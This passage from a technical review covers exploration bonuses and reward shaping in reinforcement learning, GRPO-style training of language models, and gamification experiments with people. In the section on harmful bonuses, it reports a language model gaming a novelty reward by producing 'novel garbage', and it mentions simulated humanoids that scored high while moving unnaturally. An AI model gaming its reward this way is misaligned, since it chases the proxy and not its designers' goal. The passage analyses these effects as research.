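Their explanation for the six hard games fits the theory well. Researchers had listed these games as hard because an older DQN agent couldn't score in them with random exploration, but Rainbow could. Rainbow was a better agent with fewer limitations for a bonus to compensate for, so it didn't need the bonus that had once looked necessary.

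### Learning the reward and the policy together

A designer can also let an algorithm learn the bonus. Guo and colleagues did this for tree search in Atari games, but their planner didn't itself learn. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the idea to agents that are training a neural network policy, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*.

The agent has policy weights θ and a second network with weights w, which outputs an internal reward for each observation and action. Write J_O for the objective return and J_{O+I} for the return from the objective and internal rewards together. Each round makes two updates:

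$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{O+I}(\theta),\qquad w'=w+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta'}J_O(\theta')\,\nabla_w\theta'.$$

The first update trains the policy on both the internal and objective rewards. The second calculates how a change in the internal reward would have changed the new policy, and how that would have changed the objective return. If a higher internal reward for jumping makes the agent jump more, and jumping raises the game score, the second update raises the internal reward for jumping. The second update counts only the game score, as in the optimal reward problem.

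The learned reward improved the score in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% of the human benchmark in nine. The comparison favors the learned reward, though, because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two settings and reported the best for each game, while the baseline agent kept its default settings. Choosing the best of 24 results will produce some gain by luck.

Their robot experiments are more convincing because they did no tuning for individual tasks. They withheld the objective reward and delivered the accumulated total every 20 steps, which makes it hard to tell which actions earned it. The learned reward arrives at every step. Averaged over ten runs, performance with the learned reward was significantly better in four of five tasks and worse in the fifth, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. In three of the five, an agent trained on the learned reward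 alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards.

The method accounts only for a reward's effect on the next policy update, so exploration whose benefits come much later should be hard to discover. Jackson and colleagues' gradient method had a similar weakness.

### Reward programs for robots

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adopt the formal problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto had posed and apply it to robot control. The candidates are programs written by a language model, GPT-4. The agent is a standard learning algorithm with fixed settings, and a separate task score F plays the part of the objective reward. The search looks for the program R that maximises

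$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)),$$

where 𝒜_M(R) is the policy that the algorithm learns in the simulated world M when R is its reward.

As in the other language-model searches, GPT-4 writes reward programs and revises them after agents have trained on them. Each search runs for five rounds of 16 programs, and five searches, each started afresh, produce up to 400 candidates per task. GPT-4 receives the best program from each round and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. Without this record, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

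The 29 tasks involved ten kinds of robot, including pairs of robot hands. The final rewards matched or beat rewards written by experts on 24 of the tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put the search at some disadvantage. But the search could test hundreds of candidate rewards against the same score used in the final comparison.

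The expert rewards were already shaped to guide the robot, so the 83% figure comes from comparing one internal reward with another. It doesn't measure how much better a changed reward works than the objective reward.

When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, it produced a better reward than either the human one or the one it produced alone, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. Metoyer's results are consistent with this, since much seemed to depend on a person's choice of events.

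A weakness of this method is that the task score can miss what people prefer. In one test, people watched a simulated humanoid run and described what it should do differently. Most of 20 other people preferred the gait that resulted from this feedback, although it was slower. Later reward-writing methods have the same weakness and have produced humanoids that scored high but moved unnaturally.

*Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a model called Jev instead of reward programs. Jev rates what the agent did, based on the task description and the agent's recent history, and the rating becomes a bonus. These bonuses aren't potential-based, and the paper acknowledges that their usefulness depends on both their content and their size.

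### When every sampled answer fails

Since 2025, a good deal of work on bonuses has moved to language models. The usual training method gives the model a problem, such as one from a mathematics contest, and samples a group of answers. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In GRPO, a common version, an answer with reward r_i gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

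Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all G answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Learning is limited here by a shortage of successful samples, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail on every answer in about 85% of groups of 16.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable. Answers consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an answer of T tokens, the measure of surprise is

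$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q),$$

where π gives the probability of token o_t after the question q and the earlier tokens. Dividing by T stops the model from earning more simply by writing more. On its own, this measure would reward random text, just as a bonus for prediction errors rewards watching a random television. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus and let its weight ω change during training:

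$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\right).$$

With κ = 3 and ω = 1, a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to at most −0.67, however strange it is.

They trained a model with four billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
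| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

A bonus that never faded did not improve results, possibly in part because of how GRPO computes advantages. If 16 answers all fail and score −1, their rewards differ only in the bonus. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies those differences however small the bonus weight ω has become. Unless the cap makes the bonuses equal, the model learns to favor the most unusual failed answers. A bonus that fades slowly has this effect until ω reaches zero, while switching the bonus off stops it immediately.

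The gain of 2.4 points is also modest. On one of the four sets, the 2024 AIME contest, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.3%. The set has 30 problems, so this is less than one more correct answer per attempt at the whole contest.

Counts are harder to use here than in Atari. Dai and colleagues tried sorting answers into cells by a numerical summary of their content and counting visits to each cell, but most answers landed in the same few cells. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates counts with a network that learns to predict coin flips. Each visit to a situation comes with a fresh flip of +1 or −1, and the network's best guess is the average flip, which is typically about 1/√n in size after n visits. The paper reports significant improvements over strong baselines on reasoning tasks.

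*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) deals with tasks that have no checkable answer. It averages the model's internal activations over an answer and gives a bonus to answers whose averages are unusual. The method rescales the bonus to a standard spread before adding it with a weight of 0.1. A drawback of rescaling is that the differences in bonus stay the same size however familiar the answers become, so the bonus can't fade by itself as a count-based one does.

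### Rewards for sets of answers

A designer can also reward a group of answers for containing at least one success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. From n sampled answers, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With four correct answers out of 64, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 42%.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many kinds of exploration bonus for language models and notes that other studies train on pass@k directly. If the designer cares about single answers, pass@k is then an internal reward. Its effect is easiest to see in its slope. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, which rises with p at the rate

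$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At k = 8, the rate is 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 0.06 when p is 0.5. Training on single answers has a rate of 1 at every p. The set reward therefore moves effort from problems the model solves half the time to problems it hardly ever solves. That could help a model that has stopped exploring, but it could also keep the model from improving on the problems it solves half the time. The set reward doesn't remove the shortage of successes, because a set in which every answer fails still earns nothing.

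### Credit for steps and limits on length

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution of 5,000 tokens goes wrong in one line, the correct lines share the blame. Step-by-step rewards address this delay in credit. PPO, an older method, does so with a critic, a network that estimates the final reward from an unfinished answer. Its basic signal for a step from s to s′ is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

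This is Ng, Harada and Russell's shaped reward with the critic's estimate V as the potential. If γ is 1 and the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after a faulty line, that line gets a reward of −0.4.

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PPO averaged 46.5% and GRPO 48.2%, so PPO's finer credit brought no overall advantage. The two methods also differ in other ways, and the critic's estimates may have been poor. Dai and colleagues then trained several critics on different samples of the data and added a bonus where the critics disagreed. The average was 46.6% with two critics, 48.5% with four and 48.6% with sixteen. The disagreement shrank over training, much as a count-based bonus would.

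An added reward in potential-based form has no effect in GRPO, although that form is an obvious way to make the reward safe. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards for a whole answer add up to minus the potential of the question. Every answer in the group gets the same amount, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the shaping cancels out. It can matter only in methods that assign credit to separate steps, where how much it helps depends on how good the potential is.

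Length terms compensate for limited context. A model has a fixed budget of tokens and fails if it runs out before giving an answer. A simple penalty is zero until the answer enters the last L tokens of the budget, then rises linearly to 1, so an answer that stops halfway through those tokens loses 0.5. DAPO, a successor to GRPO, includes a similar gradual penalty. Because a long answer can still be correct, the penalty changes which answers earn the highest reward, and the model may learn to skip necessary work rather than to be brief.

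Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, kept this penalty in both their baseline and the agents with a novelty bonus, so their results are evidence about the bonus, not the penalty.

### Bonuses that made the model worse

Their paper is mainly about the harm a bonus can do. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave a novelty bonus to every answer, training became unstable because a model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". They then restricted the bonus to correct answers:

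$$r=r_{\text{correct}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]+r_{\text{length}}.$$

The first term is 1 or −1 and the last is between −1 and 0, so any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. The novelty term applies RND, the method used on Atari games, to the model's internal activations.

This removed the exploit, but the restricted bonus still damaged the model. Adding it to DAPO made the answers more varied, but slightly lowered the mathematics scores and left the model worse at general knowledge than before training. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a reward for mathematics covers a tiny part of what a language model knows. The model could forget most of an encyclopedia without losing any reward. An agent in a grid world starts out knowing nothing, so exploration can't damage it in this way.

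One proposal is to keep the novelty bonus away from the model that people will use. One copy of the model, the explorer, trains with the bonus. A filter then keeps the shortest correct answer to each problem, among those that fit the token budget and aren't repetitive. A second copy, the student, learns from at most 500 of these answers per round and then trains without the bonus. When there are several rounds, the weight of the explorer's bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over them.

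The student beat DAPO with all three base models tested when both were trained for the same number of steps, and it also beat DAPO trained for four times as long. Its pass@64 was higher, so the gain didn't come from narrowing the range of the model's answers. But the novelty bonus doesn't account for the whole gain. Filtering for quality as well as correctness strongly improved the results, and learning from short, correct solutions could help a student even if they weren't very novel.

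### Why large experiments seldom isolate a limit

Large systems have several limits at once, and a single change often affects more than one of them. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that an influential agent that used pseudo-counts also learned from whole-episode returns, a change that greatly improves DQN for reasons unrelated to exploration. Taïga and colleagues likewise suspect that changes in network design explain much of the recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge.

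A single bonus can also act on more than one limit. Dai and colleagues prove that their bonus raises the probability of surprising correct answers most and lowers the probability of confident wrong answers most. Without the bonus, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but the bonus preserved the difference in confidence throughout training. The higher accuracy might therefore come from finding new solutions, punishing overconfidence, or both.

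The result can also depend on which network the designer tests. In Malegaonkar and colleagues' fork task, the bonus mainly helped the weaker networks, so a designer who tested only one network could have concluded either that the bonus works or that it doesn't.

A better test would deliberately vary one limit. For example, if a bonus makes up for a shortage of successful samples, its benefit should shrink as the designer draws more answers per problem. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their agent answers questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs, and they measured its success with zero to five searches and up to 64 attempts.

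The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Before training, the model could solve 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts with five searches. Training on the plain reward for correct answers raised this to 81. Another agent received an extra reward of 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of paragraphs that was new in the current training batch. The number of questions it could solve grew less than with the plain reward, but the comparison is uneven because its training stopped at step 700 of 1,000.

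Zhai and colleagues' analysis of the plain reward suggests why the bonus helped little. Training had mostly improved how the agent used the paragraphs it found, rather than what it searched for, and a bonus for finding new paragraphs doesn't help the agent use them.

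## Experiments with people who plan only a few steps ahead

People are short-sighted planners too. They put off work whose benefits come later, and they avoid an immediate loss even when accepting it would lead to a larger gain. An experimenter can't change what a person wants, but can attach points or money to each choice and measure how well the person does on the original task. The original payoffs serve as the objective reward, and the payoffs the person sees stand in for the internal reward.

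### Points that make the best choice look best

In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, Lieder and Griffiths (2016) computed such points by potential-based shaping, with the true value of each state as its potential. (Gamification is the use of points, badges and other game elements outside games.) The best choice therefore also had the highest immediate payoff, as in the three-step walk.

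In an online experiment, players flew a plane between six cities. Each city had two outgoing flights with a displayed profit or loss, and after every flight the round had a 1 in 6 chance of ending. The only profitable route was a loop of four flights, worth 140 − 30 − 70 − 30 = 10 points. Most players without help avoided it because one of its flights lost 70 points.

For one group, the displayed payoffs included the optimal points, so the best flight from every city showed +2 and the other flight showed 0 or less. A second group got points from a rough potential based on each city's distance from the city where the 140-point flight starts. A third group got 50 points for every flight that brought them closer to that city, with no penalty for moving away. Players didn't know about the added points, and the scores below count only the original payoffs.

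| Points added | People | Median objective reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −18.75 |
| 50 for each flight towards the city | 49 | −21.25 |
| Rough potential | 40 | −5.00 |
| Optimal points | 47 | 5.00 |

Perfect play earns about 9 points per round on average. The optimal points closed roughly 85% of the median player's gap to that score, and the rough potential closed about half.

The 50-point rule failed for the same reason as the reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal. One loop of three flights earns −70, −70 and 140 points, for a total of zero. After Lieder and Griffiths added the 50-point bonuses and lowered every payoff by a constant to keep the average the same, this loop appeared to earn 37 points per lap, against 26 for the longer, profitable loop. Players in this group got worse with practice, choosing the right flight from one key city less often in their last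 five rounds than in their first five.

This compares against one badly designed rule, though. If the rule had also penalized moving away from the city, it would have been close to the rough potential, which did help.

### Stars without monetary value

Adding money to every choice is expensive, so a second experiment used stars that only raised the player's rank in the game. It had 316 players and used the same flights, with payoffs in dollars and a tenth as large. Without help, the median player lost $0.73 per round. When the payoffs included the optimal points, the median player gained $0.42. Stars that showed the points separately had no clear effect, and the median player lost $0.50. When the stars showed the sum of points and payoff, the median player gained $0.17.

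The separate stars may have failed because players had to add two numbers, or because they cared less about stars than about dollars. At the city where most people went wrong, the right flight lost $7 and earned 7.9 stars, while the other lost $3 and earned 2.6. A player who looks one flight ahead will accept the extra $4 loss for 5.3 more stars only if they value each star at 75 cents or more. People may give the stars less weight than a simulated agent would, since the agent adds such points to its reward in full.

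The combined stars avoid this problem, but they also work as advice. The instructions told players in that group that they would earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars. Players could follow this advice without caring about the stars themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the stars acted as a reward.

### Essays with a distant deadline

The same research group then tried the method on procrastination. They offered people $20 for finishing five tedious writing assignments within ten days, and much less for finishing only some. The optimal points for an assignment reflected how much closer it brought the person to the $20, so harder assignments were worth more points.

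| To-do list | People | Finished all five |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 58.6% |
| Same points for every assignment | 28 | 53.6% |
| Optimal points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Optimal points shown as virtual dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

The points mainly got people started. About 87% of those with optimal points finished the first assignment, compared with 60% of the others, and nearly everyone who finished one went on to finish all five. The groups were small, and if we set aside the virtual dollars, which may have reminded people of the real bonus, the advantage over equal points is seven people.

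Everyone had to finish all five assignments to earn the bonus, so this experiment didn't test whether points help people choose between tasks. The next experiment tested this with a to-do list of ten assignments, half belonging to a project worth $20 and half to an equally long project worth $1. One group got points in proportion to the length of each assignment. The optimal method gave negative points for work on the $1 project.

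Only 11% of people with optimal points worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of those without points and 42% of those with points for length. People with optimal points also finished the $20 project slightly more often (42%, compared with 35% and 37% in the other groups), but differences that small could easily be due to chance. The optimal points clearly kept people from wasting work on the $1 project, but the experiment didn't show that they helped people finish the $20 project.

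### When the designer must know the person's bias

The designer of optimal points doesn't need to know how short-sighted the person is, an advantage that matters more for people than for programs. The same points work for someone who considers only the next step, someone who looks five steps ahead and someone who gives later steps too little weight. But the designer has to attach points to every choice, and the person has to count them in full.

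In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) study how a designer with a limited budget for incentives decides which choices to change. That decision depends on how the person making the choices plans. In one of their models, the person ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps. In another, the person has a present bias and divides a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, $10 in 100 days is worth about 0.099 to this person and $11 in 101 days about 0.108, so they prefer to wait for the $11. But $10 today is worth 10 and $11 tomorrow is worth 5.5, so the same person takes the $10.

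Yu and Ho prove that a designer who mistakes a short-sighted person for a perfect planner can get an arbitrarily small fraction of what the right incentives would have earned. They also prove that finding the best incentives within a budget is NP-hard, so they compute the changes to payoffs approximately.

They then recruited 300 online workers to play games on a 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a payoff. The workers could see payoffs only one, two or three squares away. One group played with the true payoffs, and another with altered ones. A third saw the true payoffs but was sometimes offered a bonus for moving in a particular direction. The budget was large enough that anyone who behaved as the model predicted would play optimally.

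| Group | Extra objective reward | Cost of the incentives | Moves that the short-sighted model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | – | – | 53.8% |
| Altered payoffs | 142.9 | 73.7 | 54.2% |
| Offers of a bonus | 119.2 | 50.3 | 68.7% |

Both kinds of incentive brought in about 69 points more than they cost. The designer can use one set of altered payoffs for many players but has to pay for the offers again with each player, so the offers are not as cheap as they look.

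The last column provides evidence that a simulation can't. A simulated agent usually plans exactly as the designer assumes, but these workers departed from the model on almost half their moves with altered payoffs, and the incentives still helped. However, Yu and Ho imposed the short-sightedness by hiding distant payoffs, so they knew how far each worker could see and had to guess only how the worker would use that information. The flight game and the writing assignments are better evidence on people's natural limits, which nobody had measured.

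People's natural limits also vary. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) gives an example in which an arbitrarily small difference in present bias leads to very different behaviour. It therefore examines how to design incentives that work across a range of biases, and how much larger the promised reward must be than when the person's bias is known.

Incentives can also be tailored to the individual. In *Overcoming Temptation*, Sukumar, Ward and colleagues (2022) studied customised bonuses for people who tend to give up a larger, later reward for a smaller one now. These bonuses made players more patient in an online game about waiting in a queue, according to Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Gamification of Behavior Change*.

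Incentives also worked outside games, in a larger field trial in India where Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker paid people to walk. Averaged across all the payment schemes, the incentives raised daily steps by about 20% and improved blood sugar control. This average doesn't show whether fitting the payments to people's impatience added anything.

### Points for drinking water

Lieder and colleagues also used optimal gamification in daily life, with a chatbot that helped people form a habit of drinking water at a set moment each day. Their model gives the habit a strength s between 0 and 1. Each success moves s a tenth of the way towards 1, and each failure lowers it by a tenth. Drinking the water takes an effort of 1 − s, so it gets easier as the habit strengthens.

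This model's value function gives 13(1 − s) points for a success, rounded to a whole number. Someone who drank the water on two of the previous seven days starts at s = 2/7, so they earn 9 points for the next success or lose 4 for a failure. As the habit strengthens, the points for success shrink towards zero.

During the three weeks with points, people reported drinking the water on 14.7 of 21 days on average. Two comparison groups, one with reminders and praise and one with neither, each averaged 11.6 days. The analysis covered 118 people. None of the groups got a simpler point system, so the result doesn't show that the formula was better than, say, a fixed 5 points per success.

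Some of the three extra days may also have been falsely reported, because people earned points by telling the chatbot that they had drunk the water and lost points by admitting that they hadn't. Potential-based points prevent people from profiting by doing and undoing the same step, but not from reporting a step they never took.

The advantage disappeared when the points stopped. Over the next two weeks, people in all three groups reported drinking the water about five days a week, up from fewer than two before the study, and the groups did not differ significantly. Fewer than 30 people per group provided complete data, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit. But every group set a goal and tracked it, and these two steps seem to have produced most of the lasting change.

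### More focus without more progress

In *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*, Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024) used points to keep people from getting distracted at their computers. Users chose a task and listed the programs and websites it required. They lost 2.5 points for switching to anything else and another 1.3 for every seven seconds they stayed away, and they earned 1 point for returning. Users therefore couldn't gain points by leaving and coming back.

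Of the 235 volunteers, 127 completed the study. Those who received points and feedback messages had an average focus score of 300, compared with 126 for a group that used the program without feedback. They also rated themselves as more productive and more motivated. The effect on focus scores is very large, but the score is calculated from the points themselves, so it measures how well people pursued the internal reward.

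The closest thing to an objective reward was progress on a goal that each person had set at the start, such as finishing a paper. The group with points reported slightly less progress than the other group (13.7 against 16.0), but the difference could be due to chance. People can stay in the right program without doing the most useful work in it. The study also lasted only 12 days, which may have been too short for better focus to affect larger goals.

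There was also no clear sign that the feedback improved people's ability to focus without help. The feedback group's focus scores didn't rise significantly faster over the sessions, and the group did no better on a standard attention test afterwards.

Badly chosen points can do harm. Lieder and colleagues cite a study of Habitica, a to-do list app in the form of a role-playing game, in which most users experienced counterproductive effects. They suggest that optimal points might reduce these effects, but they did not test this in their studies.

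### Finding the value function

All these methods require someone to work out the value of each choice first. That was easy with six cities. For the writing assignments, the researchers asked other people beforehand how unpleasant each one was, then calculated a value for every set of assignments a person might have finished. But the number of sets doubles with each added task.

*Optimal to-do list gamification* (2020) develops an approximate method for calculating points that treats a to-do list as a hierarchy of goals and tasks. A follow-up, *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (2021), compares approximate points with exact ones in 28 cases and finds no loss of performance. But the workers in those cases were simulated, and always chose the task with the most points unless slacking off was worth more. The comparison shows that the approximation is good enough for that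 model, but provides no evidence about people.

Faster computation also can't correct a wrong description of the problem. If someone overrates a project in their to-do list, the points will draw them towards it, much as a mistaken potential drew the one-step planner into the cupboard. Experiments on a related method, which teaches people planning strategies instead of giving them points, suggest how serious such errors can be. Kemtur, Jain and colleagues note in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models* that existing methods for discovering these strategies need an accurate model of the decision. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Robust Strategy Discovery* reports that ordinary computer tutoring no longer improved people's decisions when the model was badly biased, but a tutor that allowed for many possible errors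 in the model still helped.
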